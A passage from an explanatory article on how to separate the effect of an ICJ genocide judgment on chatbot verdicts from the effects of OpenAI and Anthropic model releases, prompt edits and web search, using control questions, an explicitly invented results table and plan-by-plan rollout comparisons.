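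The judgment may have legal implications for Gaza, so the Gaza question isn't a pure control. Janina Dill, a professor of international law at Oxford, called the judgment "very instructive" for the other genocide cases before the Court, according to Outlook India. The Gaza question is therefore more useful as a second result than as a baseline to subtract, and the question about the 2003 invasion of Iraq can serve as the control.

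#### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI changed models both before and after the judgment. It began rolling out GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October, according to its list of releases. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but was at first available only in the API and in two parts of ChatGPT for professional work and coding. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol began to reach ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 November, four days after the judgment.

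OpenAI's own test results suggest two ways the new model could change answers about the judgment. At the highest reasoning level, it scored 64.5% on a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, up from 54.4%, so it may find the Court's documents more often. It also followed users' instructions on difficult requests 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5%. If that improvement extends to system prompts, and ChatGPT's prompt contains a rule about disputed subjects, the new model would follow the rule more often and give fewer verdicts, even if the prompt stayed the same.

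Fortunately for researchers, the old model is still there. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that users can still select GPT-6 from the menu. A researcher with a paid account can put the same question to both models in the same hour, with the same web to search. In an invented example, these are the shares of "yes" answers with search on:

| | GPT-6, 18 November | GPT-6, 25 November | GPT-6.2, 25 November |
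|---|---|---|---|
| Rohingya | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Gaza | 40% | 43% | 50% |
| Iraq (control) | 55% | 55% | 61% |

A user who kept the default model would have seen the Rohingya rate rise by 18 points and the Gaza rate by 10. With GPT-6 on both dates, the rises are 10 and 3 points. The change of model adds 8, 7 and 6 points to the three questions, which suggests that GPT-6.2 is somewhat more likely to answer "yes" to such questions in general. Without the middle column, the researcher could have overestimated the judgment's effect on the Rohingya question by nearly a factor of two.

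The 10-point rise under GPT-6 could still come from a prompt edit in the same week or an unannounced change to GPT-6 itself. Running GPT-6 with search off on both dates would test this. If the search-off rate stayed at 60%, retrieval would be the likely cause. With 200 answers in each cell, every difference in the example has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points either way. About 1,000 answers per cell would reduce that to roughly 4.

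The gradual rollout offers another comparison. According to KultureGeek's *GPT-6.2 devient disponible dans ChatGPT après Work et Codex*, subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got the new model first, and users of the Free and Go plans were not included. Both groups could read the same news. If the verdict rate jumped on 20 November in both groups, the new model can't be the reason. If it jumped after 23 November only on the plans that got the new model, the news is unlikely to be the reason. The plans may differ in other ways, such as how much they search, so the researcher should compare how the rate changed within each plan, not the rates themselves. Because the rollout took time, the model name in the menu is a safer guide than the date to which model a user had.

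#### Anthropic's releases

Claude is easier to study around this judgment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, as is the company's latest published version of the Claude Opus 5 prompt. That left ten days to measure the new model before the judgment. Measurements taken from 5 to 25 November would have mixed the effects of the release, the prompt edit and the judgment.

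Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same cutoff, June 2026, so if their answers on Gaza differ with search off, later news is unlikely to be the reason. Other differences in training are more likely. Asking both models about dated events from the spring of 2026 can check this. Anthropic also says testers found that the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones, and a clearer style might turn some hedged answers into verdicts.

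#### The second half of the test

Training on the judgment has yet to affect the models' answers. A researcher can prepare by saving answers, pages and prompts now, and by running the current snapshots with search off and with the summary from the briefing test. KultureGeek reports that GPT-5.6 Sol will be removed from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, though endoflife.date lists no shutdown date for it in the API.

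The first models trained on the judgment could appear in early 2027, well before the ICJ is likely to decide the case against Israel. The researcher can then ask both questions again with search off, and use the briefing test if the new model also gives more verdicts on Gaza.
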